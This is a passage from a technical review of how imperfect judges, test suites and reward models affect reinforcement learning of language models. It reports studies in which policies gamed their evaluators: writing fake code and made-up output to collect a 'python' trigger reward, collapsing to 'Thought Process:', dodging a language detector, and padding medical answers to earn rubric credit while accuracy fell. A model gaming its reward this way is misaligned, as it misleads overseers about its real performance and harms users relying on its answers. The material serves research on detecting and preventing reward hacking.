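A weak judge can't reach that level. For example, a policy and a judge might each answer 900 of the same 1,000 true-or-false questions correctly. The judge marks the policy wrong whenever their answers differ, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong. If they never make a mistake on the same question, the judge rejects the policy's 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. So even in this favourable case, a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels,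 ρ², is 0.44 here, so each true label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone.

If the two models share half their mistakes, as related models might, the judge rejects only 100 answers, again half of them correct, and accepts 50 of the policy's 100 mistakes. Each true label is then worth only about 1.25 labels used without the judge. If the judge made just ten mistakes, none of them shared with the policy, each label would be worth nearly ten. Cheap scores can therefore replace most of the labels when the judge is much better than the policy.

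Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation. Using a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a leading model of the time judged a much weaker one. They also show that a judge's agreement with true labels is a poor guide to how well it can rank models. Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, and without further assumptions a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to be sure of ranking them correctly.

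The theorem is about measuring a policy, so it doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from the judge's scores. It also doesn't apply if an answer key or a test suite makes the judge more accurate at scoring attempts than the policy is at producing them. It matters most when a policy has caught up with a judge that has no such help.

A developer can reduce the error somewhat further by accepting a small bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled set to find plausible ranges for the judge's true and false positive rates. They then estimate those rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the judge's rates within the ranges. This reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they treated the judge's more and less confident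 scores separately. The squared error of a simple average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but the method still needs human labels to set the ranges.

### Who bears the cost

Much of the money goes to the experts who write tasks and criteria, who receive about $2 of every $3 that laboratories pay, on Mercor's ratio. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data labellers around the world, and Мінфін reports that the work can pay thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes draining.

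Vendors have to manage these people and check what they produce. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't very hard to find, and that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Another said that only this difficulty kept the company from earning more. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories worried about contractors using language models to do the work. If that happens, the laboratory pays an expert's rate for a model's judgement, and an audit that uses the same contractors may not detect this.

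Models now do some of the checking. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS, though "employees" probably excludes its contractors, and the company doesn't say how much of the model spending goes to quality control. Laboratories bear the cost of faults that vendors miss, through wasted training runs and their own audits. Several are also building their own environments, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

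Costs are hardest to recover in fields with few tasks. Copying a hypothetical specialised application costs $300,000, and it has only ten useful tasks, at $1,000 each. With 320 attempts per task, the evaluators make 3,200 judgements at about $97 each. An expert who needs half an hour per attempt would cost $75 per attempt, so labelling is cheaper. With 300 tasks, each evaluator judgement would cost $6.25, much less than the expert.

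This favours programming, spreadsheets and other work with many similar tasks, where Barber and Denain's interviewees expected most of the growth. A company that makes specialised software has an advantage because it already has the application and knows how customers use it. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, although the terms are not public.

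## How evaluator errors change what the loop learns

Under filter-and-imitate, an evaluator's false positives go straight into the training data. They make up a larger share of that data when the policy is right less often, as the earlier example with harder tasks showed.

Take an evaluator that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.85. For a policy with accuracy a, the formula for the correct share of the training data is

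share correct = 0.95a / (0.95a + 0.10(1 − a))

If the policy is right 30% of the time, the share is 0.285/0.355, or 80%. On a harder task, where the policy is right 5% of the time, the share falls to 0.0475/0.1425, or 33%.

Even at 33% correct, the training data is much more accurate than the policy that produced it. On the harder task, the policy makes one correct attempt for every 19 wrong ones. Filtering multiplies that ratio by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which leaves one correct attempt for every two wrong ones. If training makes the policy reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions, and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, accuracy rises from 5% to 33%, then 83%, then 98%. A policy that starts at 30% rises to 80% and then 97%, so the harder task needs about one extra round.

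Because only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters here, a strict evaluator can be better than one with a higher J. An evaluator that accepts half of the correct attempts and 1% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.49 but a ratio of 50. On the harder task, 72% of the data it accepts would be correct. However, the policy would need more computing time, because it would have to make about four times as many attempts to produce the same amount of data.

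In practice, the error rates probably won't stay the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of evaluator errors in training. One evaluator, working without a reference answer, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. It also rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

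### Why the sign of J matters

GRPO also learns from rejected attempts, so the filtering arithmetic doesn't carry over directly. Rad and colleagues model what it does with a noisy evaluator. Let p be the probability that an attempt is wrong. With scores of 1 and 0, J is the average score of correct attempts minus that of wrong ones. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, p then changes at the rate

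dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is largest when the policy is right half the time. It is zero when the policy is always right or always wrong, because there is then nothing to compare.

Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy improves. If J is negative, the policy gets worse until it is always wrong, and if J is zero, it drifts. A low positive J makes learning slower but leads to the same final accuracy. With the evaluator whose J is 0.85, learning under this equation is 81% as fast as with a perfect evaluator when the policy is right 30% of the time, and 53% as fast when it is right 5% of the time.

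The result relies on several assumptions:

- The evaluator's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct, so every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing.
- Each task is separate, so what the policy learns on one doesn't affect its attempts at another.
- Updates are small, and groups are large enough for luck to average out.
- The policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the start.
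- Training has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the starting model.

Many training recipes include a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rad and colleagues show that the reward and the penalty then balance at some intermediate accuracy. A noisier evaluator weakens the reward signal relative to the penalty, so the policy ends up closer to the reference model, and extra training won't move it further away.

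To test the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B without this penalty on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each attempt against a full set of tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,410 updates:

| J | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
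| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results matched the prediction about direction well. The prediction that noise affects only speed is harder to judge, because the runs ended while their accuracies were still far apart. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have finished. The collapse at −0.1 was also surprisingly fast for such a small J, possibly because failing policies wrote answers over the length limit, which scored zero even when they might have been right and so lowered J further.

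Of the two evaluators with a J of 0.3, the one with no false negatives did worse. Rad and colleagues link this to a result about the last stage of training, but that result favours an evaluator with no false negatives. The equation offers a better explanation. Learning speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. At the starting accuracy, σ is 0.19 for the evaluator that never accepts a wrong attempt and 0.44 for the other, so the policy should at first learn 2.3 times as fast with the former. With groups of eight attempts, as in the experiment, the advantage shrinks to about 25% but still favours the evaluator that did better.

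### An error that repeats

When an experimenter flips verdicts at random, a wrong program that passes once may fail the next time it is evaluated. Most real evaluators repeat their mistakes. For example, a test suite that never tries empty input will pass a program that fails only on empty input every time, and training can then make such programs more common.

In this example with invented numbers, a policy starts with 30% correct attempts, 69% ordinary errors and 1% of one particular error. The evaluator accepts 95% of the correct attempts, 2% of the ordinary errors and every instance of the particular error. In each later round, the policy produces the three kinds of attempt in the same proportions as those accepted in the previous round.

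In the first round, the evaluator accepts correct attempts amounting to 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 of all attempts, ordinary errors amounting to 0.69 × 0.02 = 0.0138, and the particular error, amounting to 0.01. Accuracy among the accepted attempts is therefore 0.285/0.3088, or 92%. The table follows the policy through later rounds, with J recalculated after each round for the policy's new attempts. The last column shows the results for an evaluator that starts with the same error rates but gives every wrong attempt the same 3.4% chance of passing.

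| After round | Correct | Ordinary errors | The particular error | J | Correct, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0.52 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 0.1% | 3.6% | −0.02 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 96.3% | under 0.1% | 3.7% | −0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 91.5% | under 0.1% | 8.5% | −0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 67 | 49.1% | under 0.1% | 50.9% | −0.05 | over 99.9% |
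| 100 | 15.1% | under 0.1% | 84.9% | −0.05 | over 99.9% |

J falls even though the evaluator's rules stay the same, because the policy stops making the errors that the evaluator catches. By the end of the second round, nearly all the remaining wrong attempts are ones the evaluator always accepts, while it accepts only 95% of correct attempts, so J is negative and accuracy starts to fall. The sign of J in each round still shows whether accuracy will rise or fall in that round, but the excellent J at the start doesn't predict the later decline.

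The audit from the previous section could catch this problem if someone reads the attempts. Among 750 wrong attempts from the starting policy, about 11 would contain this particular error, and the evaluator would accept about 25, including those 11. A reader would notice that nearly half of the accepted attempts contain the same error, even though the overall false positive rate of 3.4% looks harmless.

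The later decline happens because the evaluator rejects 5% of correct attempts. If it accepted them all, correct attempts would always outnumber the particular error 30 to 1, and accuracy would level off at about 97%. Few real filter-and-imitate loops would run for 67 rounds, and Singh and colleagues found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds. But real training could also be worse than the illustration, because a neural network that learns an error on one task may start making it on others.

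### Random flips in experiments

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided again whether to reverse every test result for that group of attempts.

The first version of the paper reported little damage with up to 15% of groups reversed, and Zhang cites that figure. In the revised version, which covers more runs, the policy scored 89.0% late in training without noise. Its score stayed within one point of that at every noise level tested up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These are averages over a few runs on only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the paper does not establish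 a safe level of noise.

The tolerance makes sense mathematically, because reversing every score in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average update is 1 − 2q times what it would be without noise. At 20% noise, it keeps its direction and 60% of its size. For reversals like these, J also equals 1 − 2q.

Plesner and colleagues found that flipping each attempt's result separately did more damage than flipping a whole group's results together. At 10% noise, the best scores of Qwen3 and a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model fell by 3 to 5 points with separate flips and by about one point or less with group flips. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The difference probably has to do with groups in which every attempt gets the same result. If all eight attempts fail, flipping the whole group makes all eight pass, and GRPO still makes no update. If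 each attempt instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one appears to succeed. A single false success gets an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces it even though it is no better than the other seven.

Models differ in how well they tolerate reward noise, so the claim that noise only slows learning fits some training runs much better than others. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers had turned off the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

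Plesner and colleagues also tried real model judges, which predicted from the code whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 70.4%, and the score then fell to 65.2% while the judge's scores for training attempts kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, so the cause is uncertain, but rising judge scores and falling true performance would be expected if the policy was learning to make errors that the judge accepts.

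### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors deliberately. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can always find the right answer. With a perfect evaluator, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% over 500 updates. They then changed the evaluator in different ways:

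| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Mostly slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in one common mathematical format | Slower learning |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers within a certain distance of the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
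| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a perfect evaluator, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. An evaluator that rejected English rejected nearly every correct answer until Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both could then be rewarded for correct sums. But a policy couldn't avoid the false negatives if the evaluator rejected every answer to one kind of question, because it would get no useful signal on those questions.

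The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A policy that writes "Certainly!" can go on to do the sum properly, and mostly did. With "python", the policy wrote code that looked as though it would do the sum, then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over all attempts that contain the trigger t

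Here, A* is the advantage an attempt would get from a perfect evaluator. If C(t) is positive, attempts with the trigger are better than average.

In training runs with many three-token trigger phrases, common phrases with a negative C(t) led to collapse, and those with a positive C(t) led to stalling. Rare phrases with a positive C(t) could also spread and stall learning, because training rewarded them along with the correct answers they accompanied. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) tended to die out before they did any damage.

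The evaluator's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome of training. Accuracy stalled when the evaluator accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on only one side, the initial false positive rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. The policy had apparently learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

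The "python" result is also a problem for the theory about J. The evaluator still accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero, yet accuracy collapsed. In the filtering arithmetic, an error like this could at worst make accuracy level off. Rad and colleagues' model doesn't predict a collapse either, because it assumes that all wrong attempts have the same chance of passing. A real policy doesn't store correct and wrong answers separately, so training that reinforces writing fake code can also make the policy less likely to work through the sum.

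These experiments use planted errors and an easy task, but real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a case in which the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and over 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

Wrong answer keys can cause repeated errors too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier claims of robustness relied on sets of answers labeled wrong that contained some correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the answers in one such set were correct. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 9 points lower with an answer key of a model's own wrong answers than with the correct key.

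### A real test suite with gaps

Zhang tested whether the gaps in an ordinary test suite do similar damage, using 250 problems from MBPP, the same collection of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. Half the runs rewarded attempts that passed the original tests, about three per problem. The other half used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Each set of tests had five runs, and each run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model for 400 updates with eight attempts per group. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data.

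The policy trained on weaker tests had a training score 8.37 percentage points higher than the policy trained on stronger tests, but their real ability was almost the same. On 292 new problems, scored with the larger test suites, the policy trained on stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

This happened even though the weaker tests did reward wrong code. The original tests rewarded 2,821 attempts that failed the extra tests, and Zhang classified all of them using written rules that a person had approved. The code was wrong in 47.57% of these cases, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the others, the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. The estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang identified more of these faults. The figures for two other small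 models were 45.37% and 62.78%, though Zhang checked the second model less thoroughly.

A check that took little compute showed, before training, which problems would get most of the wrong rewards. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times and, among the attempts that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrong rewards during training. On problems the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on problems with no sign of trouble.

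Unlike the particular error in the illustration, the wrong programs did not come to dominate the rewarded attempts. Their share was already at its long-run level in the first few updates, and the untrained model already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong answer. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the model was already making, and found no evidence that the model learned to exploit the tests.

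One likely reason is that no single trick worked on every problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, "python" earned a reward whatever the sum, so every update could strengthen the same habit. The gaps in Zhang's tests were specific to each problem, and on the problem with the largest persistent gap, all 55 truly wrong attempts were different programs. GRPO also gives equal advantages to accepted attempts in the same group, so it doesn't favour wrong programs over correct ones when both pass. However, in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt failed the extra tests, so all the reward went to suspect code.

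The result has important limits:

- Neither set of tests led to much improvement. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark. The preregistered analysis put the likely loss from weaker tests at no more than 0.75 points, but that would still be about a third of the total gain.
- All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger policy may find errors that these models never made.
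- The main runs lasted 400 updates. Zhang later ran the two other models for 800 and found no growth in the share of groups that rewarded only suspect code. For one of them, however, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.
- The average may hide damage on some problems. On new problems where the original tests would have been weak, the Qwen model trained on stronger tests was ahead by 1.60 points, but one of the other models showed the reverse.

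There is fairly good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests do little harm over a short run with a small model. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 10,400 updates and a much more capable model, which puts it far outside the conditions Zhang tested.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the evaluator is wrong can allow for its errors in the training program. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

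The backward correction replaces each score with an estimate of the true one. If r is the evaluator's score, f the share of wrong attempts it accepts and m the share of correct attempts it rejects, the corrected score is

(r − f) / (1 − f − m)

The corrected score subtracts f, the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong attempts, from the raw score (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). It then divides the result by J = 1 − f − m, where m is the rate at which the evaluator rejects correct attempts. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, an accepted attempt scores 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The evaluator accepts 80% of correct attempts, so their average corrected score is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. Wrong attempts average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. A perfect evaluator would give the same averages, but the developer has to know both error rates to make the correction. If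 J is small, dividing by it also makes individual scores very large and training unstable.

The forward correction needs only m. It gives each accepted attempt a weight of m and each rejected attempt a weight of m − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct attempts and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the updates act only on wrong attempts, making them less likely. The average update has the same direction as it would with a perfect evaluator, but 70% of the size.

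Neither correction works if GRPO then rescales the scores, because multiplying the original scores by a fixed amount and adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the rescaling and use the corrected values directly in the update. This makes their results harder to interpret, since the corrected runs seem to differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the lack of rescaling.

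One way to estimate m, the share of correct attempts that the evaluator rejects, is to send a random sample of rejected attempts during training to TinyV, a small model that checks for correct answers the main evaluator has missed. Suppose the evaluator accepts 200 attempts and rejects 800, and TinyV reverses 5 of 80 sampled rejections. That suggests 50 missed answers among the 800, so m is about 50/250, or 20%. The method assumes that TinyV's verdicts are correct and that the main evaluator has no false positives. The second assumption is reasonable for strict answer matchers but not for weak test suites.

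With a real answer matcher and no added noise, the forward correction raised the average accuracy of each of four models on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Simply rewarding the attempts that the matcher rejected but TinyV accepted did worse than using the matcher uncorrected for three of the four models, perhaps because some of those attempts were wrong. The forward correction worked about as well when Cai and colleagues gave it a slightly wrong value of m, but the backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

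Cai and colleagues also made the evaluator reject 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, so that the errors depended partly on format. Uncorrected training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, but the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging for false negatives of this kind. However, the false positive rate was the same for every format, so the experiment did not include an error like "python" that the policy could use to get a reward every time.

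A constant correction can't fix that kind of error because it treats every accepted attempt alike. In the example above, a correct answer and a fake program would both score 1.29. Even a perfect estimate of the overall error rates wouldn't separate them, so the developer needs a better evaluator for at least some of the attempts.

Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect evaluator for some updates. Where accuracy would otherwise have stalled, using it for one in every ten updates was enough to keep the policy learning. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to use it for every second update. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger word and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

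Fixing the weakest tests may take less work when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training problems would remove about half of the rewards that the extra tests disagreed with. In some of those cases, though, the extra tests need repair instead.

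## What happens when training keeps optimising against one evaluator

An evaluator that is accurate on the starting policy's attempts may be less accurate on attempts produced later in training. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the evaluator overrates them.

Even an evaluator that is right on average overrates the attempts that training favours. Suppose the score is an attempt's true quality plus an unrelated error, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a random sample of attempts, the errors would tend to cancel out. But the best-scoring of 16 attempts has an average score of about 2.5, and half of that, about 1.25, is error.

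Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error both average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. With a noisier evaluator, more of the selection goes to waste, but quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to change as the policy changes. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the data that a reward model learns from, so it learns to prefer length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and at some point the extra length no longer helps.

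The risk grows when the policy can gain little more reward by improving its answers. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.91 because it contains a phrase that the judge rewards. GRPO's rescaling gives the eighth attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing for AI training, describes an experiment that fits this account. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences", and the evaluator secretly gave extra reward for the word "silver". When the model could improve steadily at following the rules, the word took 58 to 77 updates to appear in half of the attempts. It took about 50 when the model already had full marks for the rules, and 38 when full marks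 were almost out of reach. These are small runs with an artificial reward, so the order of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

### The reward-model curves of 2022

Researchers had often noticed this kind of decline, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, the score used for optimisation. The large model also supplied the reference score, a stronger score kept out of training and used to check the proxy.

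The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far the policy had moved. For each of the new policy's outputs, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n attempts and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 attempts and 10 for 60,000.

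If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in reference score, R, follows these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy reward keeps rising past both peaks, so a developer who has only that score can't tell when the gain starts to shrink.

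Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also varied the models and the data:

- With larger reward models, β was smaller, so the decline was gentler.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its reference score peaked at almost the same divergence.

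The experiment treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the curve fitted to reinforcement learning and fits it to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Correcting for length, a known weakness, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

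### How far a set of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone then compares M pairs of responses, and the policy uses the results to choose a response, within a divergence budget of K. They prove that

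gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because the policy can fall short in two ways. It may not move far enough from the starting model to use what the labels contain, or the labels may not contain enough to justify moving further.

If p is 1, the second term is about 9.9 with 10,000 comparisons, so a divergence above 9.9 can't raise the limit. With a million comparisons, the term is 14.5. The limit on the gain depends on the square root of this term, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by only 21%.

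To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The predicted dependence on the number of labels explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain. The fit is impressive for such a simple rule, though the labels again came from a model rather than from people. The bound explains why the gain levels off, but not why it then falls, as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves. The gain falls because training optimises against a flawed proxy further than the labels support.

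An executable check doesn't have this limit because running it on a new attempt produces new information, whereas a learned reward model only extrapolates from labels that people or models have already given.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Rubrics might seem safer than a reward model because their criteria are explicit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, GPT-4o mini judged one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged another, with everything else the same.

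A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference score. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between the two scores came from how the judges applied the criteria. Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

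| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak medical judge, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was not real, according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with the false share of new credits starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. They earned higher reference scores than the smaller policy, so they learned more, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

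The rise has a second possible cause. A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly give some criteria new credit at every check. Once the policy runs out of real improvements, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. So the share alone can't prove reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator while failing the evaluator's purpose. The panel's scores are better evidence of a problem. In the weak medical run, they rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by update 250, then slipped to 36.0% by update 450 while the training judge's scores kept climbing.

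The policy gained false credit through ordinary grading errors, not an exotic trick. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer merely implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

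### What the stronger judge fixed

A stronger judge is the most direct defence, since it gives the policy fewer errors to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 29.3% at update 200, but it fell to 27.7% by update 450. They describe this as losing a quarter of the gain, though the scores in their table give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at update 350 and ended at 31.6%.

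The weak judge was still useful, because even its final policy scored well above the untrained model. But training had turned a modest difference between the judges into a large one. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 for agreement and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, on the same macro-F1 measure that Agnoli and colleagues used. A developer looking only at those scores could easily have chosen the cheaper judge.

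The panel members' scores for agreement with the experts ranged from 79.7 to 80.9, and the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the strong runs, although all three members would have had to make the same mistake.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the trained and untrained policies' answers without using the rubrics. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

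The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In this run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics are a likely reason, since about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to meet the "should contain" criteria and loses few points for anything else it includes. Longer answers also contained more false claims, but mainly because they made more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many of the "should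 contain" criteria an answer met.

The second comparison wasn't neutral, though, because its instructions defined conciseness as a quality and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. With different instructions, the judges might have scored the trained policy higher. Nobody asked physicians or patients which answers they preferred, and each result comes from one training run. Still, the experiment shows that the same judges can reverse their verdict when the standard changes, so the gain depended heavily on the rubric.

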